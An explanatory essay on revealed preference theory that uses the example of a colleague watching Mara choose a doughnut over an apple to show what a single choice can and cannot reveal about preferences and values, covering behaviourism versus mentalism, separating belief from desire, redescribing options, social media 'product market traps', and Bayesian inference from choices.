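# Inferring Values from Choices: What a Single Choice Does and Does Not Reveal

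## Choices, preferences and values

People judge what others want by watching what they do. A parent notices which toy a child keeps going back to, and an economist studies thousands of till receipts. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for a preference inferred from what a person chose when other options were available. Such inferences are useful and very common, but they are easy to get wrong because what people choose depends on more than what they want.

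Mara is offered an apple and a doughnut at the office, and she takes the doughnut. A colleague who sees this will probably conclude that Mara likes doughnuts better than apples, and may well be right. But the colleague would have seen the same thing if Mara had chosen the doughnut for another reason. She may have misread the label and thought the doughnut was something else. She may have had no preference and picked at random. She may take a doughnut every morning out of habit, and would have taken this one even if she no longer liked them. Or she may have wanted both, the doughnut for its taste and the apple for her health, and this time chose taste.

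Even when a choice reflects a preference, an observer can mistake what the preference is about. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe someone who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, piled in alphabetical order, and picks A. The chooser ignores what is in the files and simply likes to take the top one, but an observer would naturally conclude that the chooser thinks A is the better candidate.

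### From a choice to a preference, and from a preference to a value

The colleague needs to distinguish desires, preferences and values, which people mix up in everyday speech. A *desire* is a pull towards or away from one feature of an option, and other desires can outweigh it. Mara may feel drawn to both the sugar and the idea of eating well. A *preference* ranks one option above another, taking all the chooser's desires into account, so she can want what the apple offers and still prefer the doughnut. A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake, and it helps to explain many choices in different circumstances. If Mara values her health, it should show in how she spends her weekends and whether she goes to the dentist, as well as in what she chooses at the counter.

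*Utility*, in the sense that matters here, is only bookkeeping for preferences. It is a number that an observer assigns to each option on a *menu* (the set of options from which someone chooses) so that preferred options get higher numbers:

u(doughnut) > u(apple) exactly when Mara prefers the doughnut to the apple.

Utilities of 2 for the doughnut and 1 for the alternative represent this preference, and so do 700 and 3. Only the order matters, so 2 and 1 don't mean that the person likes the doughnut twice as much. Economists can narrow the numbers down further if they also know how the person ranks gambles. Even then, Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that an observer can multiply every utility by a positive number and add a constant, and the results will still fit the person's choices. For example, adding 10 turns 2 and 1 into 12 and 11,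 so the first number is no longer twice the second.

The colleague has to take two steps to get from "Mara took the doughnut" to "Mara cares more about pleasure than about health". The first goes from the choice to a preference for this doughnut over this apple, and it fails if Mara misread the label. The second goes from that preference to a value, and it can fail even when the first is sound. *Private and Public Preferences*, a paper on revealed preference theory, gives the example of a person who joins a riot against the government. The rioter would evidently rather riot than not, which is close to a truism. It does not follow that the rioter wants a change of government, since staying on the sidelines may have looked dangerous.

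The second step is difficult partly because options come as bundles of features. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, imagines an adult watching a child swap cards with pictures of mythical creatures on them. If the adult asked why she picked a particular card and she answered "because I preferred it", the adult would suspect her of making fun of the question. The adult wanted to know what she liked about the card, such as whether it was prettier or completed a set. Knowing only that she preferred it, the adult can't tell, for any given feature, whether she chose the card because of that feature or in spite of it. Likewise, Mara may have chosen her doughnut because of the icing or in spite of it.

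### How economists came to infer preferences from choices

Revealed preference began as an attempt to do without utility. Under the leading theory of consumer behaviour in the 1930s, economists represented people's preferences with utility numbers and derived from them what people would buy. Economists widely thought that utility could not be measured, and Paul Samuelson concluded that the whole subject had a weak foundation. The stated aim of his 1938 paper was "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" (quoted in Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*).

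The existing theory placed restrictions on a consumer's demand function, which gives the amounts the consumer buys at each combination of prices and income. Samuelson tried to derive the same restrictions from a condition on choices alone. The condition was roughly that someone who takes one option when a second is available does not, on another occasion, take the second when the first is available. He derived all but one of the restrictions, and wrote at the time that he could not see that the remaining one was an important problem.

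Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with a stronger condition on choices. He also showed that the new theory and the old one had the same implications for demand. If a person's choices meet the conditions, there is a utility function that yields the same purchases. Samuelson then said he had always wanted a theory with the full implications of the old one on firmer foundations. Beck concludes that a programme intended to remove utility and preference from economics ended up developing tools for deriving utility functions from choice data.

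Those tools became useful in practice, especially after Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Beck cites a description of the usual method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Researchers observe choices from some menus, pick a family of possible utility functions, and estimate which member of the family fits those choices. They then predict that people facing a new menu will choose the option with the highest utility. Suppose Mara, who took the doughnut over the apple, also takes the apple over a rice cake. Utilities of 3 for the doughnut, 2 for the apple and 1 for the rice cake fit both choices. They also predict that she will take the doughnut over the rice cake, although nobody has ever offered her that pair. The prediction is reasonable as long as whatever led to her first two choices also applies to the third.

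### A pattern in choices, or a cause of them?

An economist can make that prediction without deciding what the ranking describes. Some economists and philosophers hold that a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses, or would choose, a view called behaviourism about preference. Others hold that it is a state of mind that produces the choices, which is called mentalism.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008) is the most uncompromising statement of behaviourism. As Dietrich and List read them, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. They also want economists, ideally, to describe choice as the maximisation of something. In a draft quoted by Econlib (2006), they called it absurd to think that evidence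 from brain science could falsify an economic theory. The Econlib writer objected that they had failed to distinguish psychology from neuroscience. Psychologists and economists both make claims about mental states, such as how likely someone thinks an event is, so their claims can contradict each other.

Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics should not be reduced to neuroscience, but they deny that anything follows from this about the mind. An economist whose only evidence was choices could still have a theory about what lies behind them. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists see only the trail that an electron leaves in a cloud chamber, yet hardly anyone doubts that electrons exist. This argument is convincing, but it shows only that preferences could be hidden causes of choices. Whether they are depends on whether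 theories that include them explain more than theories that leave them out.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls a preference a "total subjective comparative evaluation". It is total because it takes in everything the chooser finds relevant, moral scruples as well as taste. It is subjective because it is a state of the chooser which, together with beliefs, causes choices, and comparative because it ranks one option against another. Dietrich and List favour functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, a preference is whatever combines with beliefs to bring about choices. A functionalist can say that Mara has a preference without knowing anything about her neurons, much as one can say that a building has a thermostat without knowing how it works.

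The mentalists' main complaint is about explanation. If Mara took the doughnut because she preferred it, and "preferred it" means only that she took it, then nobody has explained anything, because an event cannot cause itself. Yet economists regularly cite preferences as causes of choices. This is the argument from causality. (A separate argument starts from the fact that choices also depend on beliefs.)

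Behaviourists have several replies. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) rejects the idea of explanation behind the complaint, arguing that one can also explain a choice by showing how it fits into a larger pattern. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949, comparing such an explanation to a map of England, which explains the terrain although the mapmaker worked only from the terrain. Mara's colleague might learn something from hearing that she always chooses the sweetest thing on offer, but would still not know what makes her do it.

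The behaviourist could reply more boldly that choices can cause other choices. Someone who picks coffee over tea will normally also pick a coin toss that might win coffee over one that might win tea, and on this view the first choice causes the second. Beck tests this by asking what it would take to change only the first choice. His example is the lemonade vendor in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, who keeps reaching for his own hat and ending up with another one. If a coffee drinker reached for the coffee and ended up with the tea in the same way, whatever draws the drinker to coffee would be unchanged, and the drinker would still pick the coffee toss. The two choices agree because whatever draws the drinker to coffee causes both.

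Thoma grants that a pattern of choices does not cause a choice, but argues that mentalists cannot offer a good explanation either. In her example, she drinks coffee at breakfast one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting ahead. Her flatmate can easily explain that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to keep her nerves down on the second day. It is harder for the flatmate to write down Thoma's preference between the drinks. "Coffee over tea" is wrong on the second day. Indifference would fit both days, except that the flatmate knows Thoma would have put up with some inconvenience to get the drink she chose. A consistent ranking has to be over far more detailed outcomes, such as coffee on a day without a meeting and tea on a day with one. These outcomes will probably also have to include how good the coffee is, whether milk is running low, and whether there is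 a tea drinker in the house whom she wants to impress.

Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to outcomes as detailed as "coffee on a day without meetings". Half asleep on an ordinary morning, she thinks of coffee and makes some. A meeting would have stopped her, but she doesn't think about how coffee without a meeting ranks against other outcomes. Two much simpler desires explain her behaviour, one for the taste and one for calm nerves. An observer can infer both from the pattern of her choices without supposing that she also holds a detailed ranking. If her mind does weigh the two desires unconsciously, the weighing could just as well produce a choice directly, without first producing a ranking.

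Beck answers that a preference need not resemble an everyday desire. A functionalist can use economic theory to define the role a preference plays. The preference is then the whole mechanism that produces the choice of coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, including the parts that are inactive on quiet days. Beck concedes that "she preferred it" is a shallow explanation of one person's single choice, but says the same is true on Hausman's account. More can be said when there are many choices. An observer who saw Thoma only on days without meetings would always give coffee the higher utility. This would accurately summarize the observed choices but would be false as a claim about the mechanism, because it rules out one that responds to meetings.

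This last argument works best against someone who counts only the choices a person has actually made. Thoma also counts what a person would choose, and "always coffee" is wrong about that too. But an observer then needs some basis for claims about future choices, and it is hard to see what that could be other than an idea of what motivates the drinker. Thoma can say that the drinker's simple desires provide it. The two views are then close, since both accept that something in the drinker's mind produces the choices. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which part of it to call a preference.

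### What depends on the answer

The dispute over what a preference is affects where Mara's colleague can go wrong. If a preference is a pattern in choices, the step from choice to preference is short. Once the colleague has described the options correctly, Mara's taking the doughnut over the apple is most of what it means for her to prefer it. Describing the options correctly already requires some claims about Mara's state of mind. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts this "limited mentalism" about options while still treating preference itself as a matter of behaviour. Nearly all the remaining risk of error is then in the second step, from preference to value. If a preference is a state of mind, the first step is risky too, because Mara may have taken the doughnut out of habit or by a slip while preferring the apple.

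Observing more of a person's choices does not always reveal what they value. Rubinstein and Salant describe a person who knows what would make them happy but systematically does the opposite, because of some fault or a bad rule of thumb. The person's choices are consistent, so an economist could fit a utility function to them. That function would predict the next choice well but would be a poor guide to what makes the person happy. People also have preferences that they cannot express through choices, such as preferring one season to another. Two players in a game may both prefer one outcome to another, but neither can choose between the two alone because each controls only part of what happens.

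The dispute also affects what the colleague may use as evidence. Beck borrows a case from the philosopher Francesco Guala in which two neighbours, Tony and Vince, both decline to help pay for a Christmas fair. Tony declines because he expects nobody else to give, and he is sorry that the fair will not take place. Vince declines because he hates Christmas fairs. If the rest of the street began to contribute, Tony would probably join in and Vince would not. A mentalist can easily explain why Tony's regret is a clue to this difference. It is evidence of what his preference depends on. An observer who admits only choices as evidence would have to wait until others contributed to see whether Tony joined in. Similarly, if Mara bites into the doughnut, pulls a face and looks again at the label, a mentalist colleague has learned something about her preference, even though her choice has not changed.

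## Establishing what options the chooser saw

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing that it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what Sam does at the next meal. Beck borrows this case from Thoma to illustrate the argument from belief. People choose according to what they think the options are, so people with the same preferences can choose differently when their beliefs differ. Nobody can infer a preference from a choice without assuming something about the chooser's beliefs.

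Describing the options as the chooser understood them, which is roughly what Thoma recommends, is not always enough to infer a preference correctly. On this approach, Sam chose to eat avocado cream, so the choice is evidence about Sam's taste for avocado. But in Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference*, someone knows that one of two cups holds water and the other petrol, is wrong about which is which, and picks up the petrol. This person believed the available options were exactly "taking the water" and "taking the petrol", yet it would be absurd to record a preference for petrol.

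Schwarz suggests starting from a description that would be true either way, such as "taking the cup on the left". The observer then works out what that act would lead to in each *state*, meaning each way the world might be for all the chooser knows. This method also works when the chooser is unsure what she would get. Suppose a woman can have an apple or a banana, but suspects that the apple is made of wax. A real apple has a utility of 4 for her, the banana 2 and a wax apple 0. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so the size of the gaps between utilities now matters as well as their order. Taking the apple has the higher expected utility if she is more than 50% sure that it is real. If biting into wax would be much worse for her, at −4, she needs to be more than 75% sure. An observer who sees her take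 the banana can't tell whether she was very suspicious, hated the thought of biting into wax, or just likes bananas.

### Separating belief from desire

More choices would help, but there is a limit to how much. Suppose a colleague offers Mara one of two tickets for tomorrow. The rain ticket gets her a doughnut if it rains, and the dry ticket gets her one if it stays dry. She takes the rain ticket. She may think that rain is more likely, or she may think that the chances are equal but enjoy a doughnut more on a wet day. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the two explanations might look like this:

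| | Chance of rain | Doughnut in the rain | Chance of a dry day | Doughnut on a dry day | Rain ticket | Dry ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara likes doughnuts more in the rain | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mara expects rain | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two columns, which give each ticket's expected utility, are the same in both rows. Offering Mara other prizes would not distinguish the explanations either. Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies the chance of rain by 4/3 and the chance of a dry day by 2/3. If it also multiplies every rainy-day utility by 3/4 and every dry-day utility by 3/2, the product of each chance and utility stays the same. Mara's choices depend only on those products, so she would choose the same ticket from any pair under either explanation.

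Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and Leonard Savage, in a 1954 book, both tried to work out people's beliefs and desires from their choices. Mongin (2018) notes that both base their idea of probability on betting. Ramsey begins with an event that the chooser doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. Suppose Mara prefers a doughnut to an apple, but doesn't mind whether she gets the doughnut on heads and the apple on tails or the other way round. She must then think heads and tails are equally likely. The observer can now use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a muffin for certain and a coin toss between the doughnut and the apple, the muffin's utility is halfway between the other two. The observer can then use the muffin to measure other beliefs. If she is also indifferent between the muffin and a ticket that gives her the doughnut if it rains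 and the apple if it doesn't, she thinks the chance of rain is one half.

Savage infers belief more directly. If Mara would rather bet on rain than on a dry day when either bet would win her the same doughnut, he concludes that she thinks rain is more likely. He then builds up numerical probabilities from many such comparisons.

This inference is sound only if a doughnut is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. One of Savage's axioms requires her to rank the prizes in the same order whatever the weather, and an observer can check that she does. But she can satisfy the axiom and still enjoy doughnuts twice as much in the rain. In the top row of the table, she prefers a doughnut to nothing on both wet and dry days, yet Savage's method would assign her probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 when she thinks the chances are equal. Economists call a utility that varies in this way *state-dependent*.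 In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann gave a more serious example. A man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation may prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin landing heads, even if he thinks the two are equally likely, because winning money would mean little to him if she died.

Ramsey can avoid the assumption by making the prizes whole courses of events, weather included. The observer would then have to offer Mara a coin toss between a wet day with a doughnut and a dry day with one. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who could convince people of having the power of the Almighty, but Mara is unlikely to believe that her colleague controls the weather. It would be easier, and reasonable, to ask Mara how likely she thinks it is to rain, but a strict behaviourist about preference does not admit that kind of evidence.

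### When the menu changes the option

Even a chooser who knows what is in front of her may see the options differently from the observer. A dinner guest leaves the last apple in the fruit bowl because taking it would be rude. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her choices break the condition Samuelson started from, since she chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that she is not inconsistent, and that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

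Mara may have had the same reason as the guest. If the counter held a full box of doughnuts and a single apple, her choice of a doughnut may show only that she has good manners.

An observer can make sense of the guest by describing her options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of several apples" are different options, and she ranks taking nothing between them. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, instead keep the apple as a single option and treat the norm as a limit on what she may choose. They represent the norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option forbidden on that menu. Her choice then only has to be at least as good as the other permitted options. When one apple is left, she is permitted only to take nothing, so doing so is no evidence of how much she wants the apple. An observer who uses the fuller description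 would say that she prefers going without to taking the last apple, and her behaviour fits both accounts.

In Sen's other example, which involves no such norm, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the same person would have stayed at home. The extra item would have changed what the person believed about the house, which Sen calls the epistemic value of a menu. Bossert and Suzumura explain the behaviour by distinguishing the items on a menu from their possible outcomes. This person prefers tea in a house without drugs to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine. When the invitation mentions only tea, accepting could lead to tea in either kind of house, but once the acquaintance mentions cocaine, it can lead only to the second. The person's preferences over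 outcomes are the same in both cases.

### How finely to describe an option

Redescribing options works well in these cases, but it could perhaps be made to fit any set of choices. Schwarz considers someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana. This person may prefer apples, may have wanted to leave the banana for somebody else, or may prefer whatever is on the left. The preference could even be for apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. An observer who wants to rule nothing out must include all these details in the description, and then the same option never occurs twice. As a result, no two choices can conflict, and no choice can help predict another.

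Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about which goods they end up with. Schwarz objects that people care about many other things too, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent their values. The guest with the apple is an example.

The philosopher John Broome raised a similar problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He was writing about transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. As Mamou explains, Broome argues that this requirement rules nothing out unless rationality also places some further limit on what people may prefer. Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But if the choice is between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem to go round in a circle.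 Maurice replies that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is one thing, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is another, because that would be cowardly. He now has four options, which he can rank consistently from best to worst:

1. staying at home instead of visiting Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

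The trouble is that anyone with circular preferences can do the same, however silly the preferences are.

Broome's answer is to treat two outcomes as different only if the difference would justify preferring one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for going mountaineering, then Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home. If it isn't, he may not, and his preferences are circular after all. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, but someone has to decide which reasons are good. Many philosophers in the tradition of David Hume would refuse to do so, since they think preferences can be irrational only if they are inconsistent with each other. Broome's argument challenges them in particular, because without a judgement about reasons, their one test of rationality seems to rule nothing out.

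Broome's rule is suited to judging whether Maurice is rational. It is less suited to Mara's colleague, who wants to know what Mara cares about, including things she has no good reason to care about. Suppose a superstitious guest always avoids the thirteenth chair. A chair's number doesn't justify a preference, but an observer who treats all the chairs as alike will mispredict where the guest sits.

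For inferring preferences, a better test of a description is whether it also predicts other choices. If the dinner guest left the apple because it was the last one, she should also leave the last biscuit, and she should be willing to finish the apples when she is alone at home. If she does both, we have good reason to count "the last apple" as a separate option. Several descriptions may predict equally well, but the test excludes most of those that fit only one choice because they include irrelevant details, such as the day of the week or the city.

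Theorists still disagree about how much redescription to allow. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) study people who care about what would have happened if they had decided differently, for instance because they expect to feel regret. Such people's choices can look incoherent if we record only what actually happened. Koch and colleagues show that the standard axioms for choice under risk can hold once each outcome includes what the alternatives would have brought.

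In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine the strategy of redescribing outcomes in three major cases, including Sen's. According to Schwarz, they regard modeling regret this way as "utterly unpractical". Schwarz would rather try it, keeping the simple rule of expected utility and restricting the utility function instead. The approach could well be coherent but unpractical, because an observer can see the outcome of the option someone took but usually has to guess what the other options would have led to.

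### Choices that depend on what others do

What an option amounts to can also depend on what other people do. Tony refused to help pay for the Christmas fair because he expected nobody else to, so the option he turned down was paying alone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of dependence for TikTok and Instagram among more than 1,000 American college students.

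Let u(1, X) be a student's utility from using a platform when a fraction X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the utility from staying off it. Researchers who want to know what a product is worth to its users normally compare these two, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. To find out whether the student is better off because the platform exists, they would have to compare u(1, X) with u(0, 0), the student's utility when nobody uses it. The two comparisons can give opposite answers if being left out is unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues call the result a *product market trap*:

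u(0, 0) > u(1, X) > u(0, X).

A student in the trap uses the platform because the only alternative the student can choose alone is to be off it while everyone else is on it. The student would still prefer that nobody used it.

The researchers asked each student to choose repeatedly between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money. They raised or lowered the offer after each answer until they knew the student's price to within $20. They told the students that a computer would generate the real offer, and that anyone selected for the study would receive that amount if it was above their indicated price. Asking for more could therefore make a student lose the deal but could not increase the payment.

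Users of each platform went through this procedure three times. They first gave a price for leaving while everyone else stayed. They then gave a price for leaving when the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to leave too, in return for payment. Finally, they chose whether all the participating students, themselves included, should deactivate their accounts together. Here the price could be negative, because students could give up money to make it happen. The average answers were:

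| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | wanted $55 | wanted $47 |
| Leaving when others had been asked to leave | wanted $39 | wanted $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Taken at face value, the TikTok figures mean that the average user was $24 worse off than if the whole group had left, and that leaving alone would have made that user another $55 worse off. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid for the others to leave.

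About 70% of student users still asked for money to leave, even after the researchers had asked everyone else to leave. The trap therefore isn't only that everyone is waiting for someone else to go first.

The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether the students just disliked technology companies, or other people staring at their phones. Students valued the map apps less when everyone would lose them together, but the average value remained well above zero. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) looked at people who kept using a platform that they wished their whole network would leave. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of the TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram users.

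One main weakness of the experiment is that the joint deactivation never took place. The researchers had said they would carry it out at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but they did not reach that share anywhere. Students in the Instagram survey had put the chance of it happening at about 45% on average, so they had some reason to take the question seriously. Still, the figures for leaving together are less reliable than they would be if the students had seen others paid to leave.

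The sample was also self-selected. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The averages are therefore a poor guide to students in general. They are better evidence that the trap exists, since many people who demanded money to quit on their own would have paid for everyone to quit.

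Someone who watched these students open TikTok every day could correctly infer that they preferred using it to being the only person who didn't. But it would be wrong to infer that they were glad it existed, because a campus without TikTok had never been one of their options.

### Questions about Mara's options

Mara's colleague can now ask some more careful questions about what happened at the counter.

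- **What did she think each item was, and how sure was she?** If she ate a doughnut from the same box yesterday, she probably knew what she was getting. If the label was new, or she had left her glasses on her desk, the colleague should be more cautious.
- **What did she think might come of each choice?** The office apples may often be mealy. In that case her leaving one shows little about whether she would choose a doughnut over a good apple, and the colleague could ask her what she expected.
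- **What else was on the counter, and was anything off limits?** It matters whether there was one apple or a dozen, and whether she thought that somebody had reserved it.
- **What did she expect other people to do?** If everyone else was sitting down to coffee and doughnuts, the alternative was to be the only person eating an apple.
- **Which of these things would have changed her choice?** The colleague can find out by putting out a full bowl of good apples with clear labels, at a time when nobody else is around. If Mara still takes a doughnut, "a doughnut rather than an apple" is probably a fair description of the choice as she saw it.

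## Calculating what one choice shows

Suppose the colleague is satisfied, after these questions, that Mara saw a simple choice between a doughnut and a good apple. Taking the doughnut is then some evidence that she prefers it, and the colleague can work out how much from two kinds of numbers. A *prior probability* is how likely the colleague thought an explanation was before seeing the choice. A *likelihood* is how probable the choice would be if that explanation were true.

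People sometimes take the option they like less, perhaps because of a passing mood or a lapse of attention. Suppose Mara takes the doughnut 73% of the time if she prefers doughnuts and 27% of the time if she prefers apples, and the colleague has no idea beforehand which she prefers. Suppose also that 200 people are in Mara's position, and half of them prefer doughnuts. Of the 100 who prefer doughnuts, 73 take one, and so do 27 of the 100 who prefer apples. So 100 people take a doughnut, and 73 of them prefer doughnuts. Seeing Mara take a doughnut once therefore raises the colleague's probability that she prefers doughnuts from 50% to 73%.

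*Bayes' rule* gives the same answer. It multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

P(prefers doughnuts, given that she took one) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

The answer equals the likelihood only because the colleague began with even odds. If Mara had been talking about her diet all week, the colleague might have started out 80% confident that she preferred apples. The same choice would then raise the probability of a doughnut preference from 20% to 40%, and the colleague should still think she probably prefers apples. In both cases the choice multiplies the odds of a doughnut preference by 73/27, or about 2.7. This *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the choice supports a doughnut preference over an apple preference, whatever the colleague believed beforehand.

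Priors often come from the observer's own tastes. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, discuss an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik in which an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand for food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69% of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the younger children may have been reasoning sensibly. A child whose family mostly shares its tastes has had little reason to think that tastes differ, and needs more than one counterexample to be persuaded.

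### How much information a choice carries

One *bit* is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely. If Mara always took what she preferred, her choice would settle the colleague's question, so it would carry one bit. At 73%, most of the colleague's uncertainty is still there. The standard formula puts it at

−0.73 log₂ 0.73 − 0.27 log₂ 0.27 ≈ 0.84 bit,

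so the choice carries only about 0.16 bit on average.

A choice from a pair has only two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, however reliable the chooser. A choice among m options carries at most log₂ m bits, which is about 2.6 for six options. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) uses this limit to prove the minimum number of comparisons needed to find a complete ranking. There are 120 ways to rank five snacks, so finding the right ranking takes 6.9 bits, or at least seven choices between pairs from someone who never makes a mistake. If every choice were as noisy as Mara's, it would take at least about 40.

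### When something else explains the choice

The colleague now remembers that the doughnuts were closer to the door. Perhaps Mara just takes whatever is nearest, whichever she prefers. Someone like that would have taken the doughnut about 95 times in 100. If the colleague gives this explanation a prior of 20% and splits the rest evenly, the calculation looks like this:

| Explanation | Before the choice | Chance of taking the doughnut | Product | After the choice |
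|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts | 40% | 73% | 0.292 | 49.5% |
| Prefers apples | 40% | 27% | 0.108 | 18.3% |
| Takes whatever is nearest | 20% | 95% | 0.190 | 32.2% |

The products add up to 0.59, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A preference for doughnuts is still the most likely explanation, at about 50%, but its probability has grown by only about a quarter, while the probability of "takes whatever is nearest" has grown by more than half. The nearness explanation gains the most because the choice was most probable under it. The colleague might miss this and feel that Mara has just confirmed a liking for doughnuts.

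If the apple had been nearest, choosing the doughnut would have been much better evidence, because someone who takes whatever is nearest would have done so only 5 times in 100. The probabilities of the three explanations would then be about 71%, 26% and 2%.

A default, an option somebody has selected in advance, can also explain a choice. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, told 120 American adults about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate for a snack. The children's parents had put a star on the bowl they had picked. Participants rated each child's preference from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more). A child who took broccoli was rated 1.43 on average when the star was on the chocolate and 2.05 when it was on the broccoli, presumably because in the second case the child might only have been doing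 what the parents wanted.

The star made almost no difference to the ratings of children who took chocolate, which averaged 3.87 with the star and 3.84 without it. The researchers reason that a child who takes chocolate with the parents' blessing probably still does so because the child likes chocolate. This is plausible, but both averages are so close to 4 that participants had hardly any room to express a difference.

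### What the chooser turned down

Mara turned down only an apple. Her choice would have been better evidence if she had also turned down a muffin and a slice of cake. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give a small worked example with three candies, X, A and B. Each has a utility of either 1 or 2 for the chooser, and the observer begins by thinking there is a 40% chance that X has a utility of 2. The utility of a bag is the sum of the utilities of the candies in it. The chooser picks a bag with a probability proportional to exp(U), where U is the bag's utility. (With utilities of 2 and 1, this rule gives the 73% and 27% in Mara's case.) The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

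| Bag taken | Bags left | Chance that X has a utility of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | A; B | 56% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X and A | B | 45% |
| X and A | X and B | 40% |

In the bottom row, the observer learns nothing about X, because the chooser was going to get it anyway. In the row above, the chooser may have wanted A in particular or just more candy.

Rejected options provide more evidence about a person's values when they are attractive. Suppose one person gives a doughnut a utility one higher than an apple, and another likes the two equally. Under the same rule, the first person is about 1.5 times as likely as the second to take the doughnut when the apple is the only alternative, and 2.1 times as likely when there are five alternatives as good as the apple. If four of those five are replaced with stale rice cakes that neither person would touch, the ratio returns to 1.5.

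Duplicate options should not count either, but the exp(U) rule counts them. In an example from the economist Daniel McFadden, a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and then the bus company adds an identical blue one. Jern and colleagues concede that their model would wrongly infer a stronger liking for driving from a commuter who turned down both buses than from one who turned down a single bus. Similarly, Mara's colleague learns almost nothing more about her taste for doughnuts from a second apple on the counter.

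To test whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing what someone had chosen and what they had rejected. The options were bags of candy for about half of the students and sets of electric shocks for the rest. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked candy X, or could tolerate shock X. The researchers compared this ranking with one calculated by Bayes' rule, without adjusting the calculation to fit the students' answers. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks.

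Two models that used only part of the calculation did worse. One ranked the choices by how likely they would be if X were the chooser's favourite, and its correlation for candy was −0.51. It ranked cards with only one bag highest, because a person who loves X is certain to take the only bag there is. The students ranked those cards lowest, because everybody else would take that bag too. The other model ranked choices by how surprising they were overall, and its correlation was 0.74. It ranked some choices too high, such as taking one of four bags that all contained X. Nobody could have guessed which bag the chooser would take, but the choice shows nothing about X.

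Psychologists had explained such judgements with rules of thumb, such as counting the things the chooser gave up. Jern and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of ten such features to most of the cards and used it to predict the order of the others. For candy, its average correlation was 0.77, against 0.98 for the Bayesian model. The result for shocks was much less clear. A version of the feature model designed to avoid over-fitting reached 0.88, against 0.90 for the Bayesian model, and a single feature did better than the Bayesian model for 21 of the 39 students in the analysis. Many people may well use a shortcut when all the options are bad.

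Rules of thumb can also conflict. Lee takes a bag containing X and A and leaves two other bags of two candies each, while Rachel takes X on its own and leaves two single candies. Lee gave up more, but it is clearer what Rachel wanted. The Bayesian model slightly favours Rachel as the one who likes X more, and so did participants in a second experiment. In a third experiment, people thought a repeated choice was better evidence than a single one. Repetition would add nothing if people expected choosers always to take what they prefer, so they seem to expect some randomness in choices.

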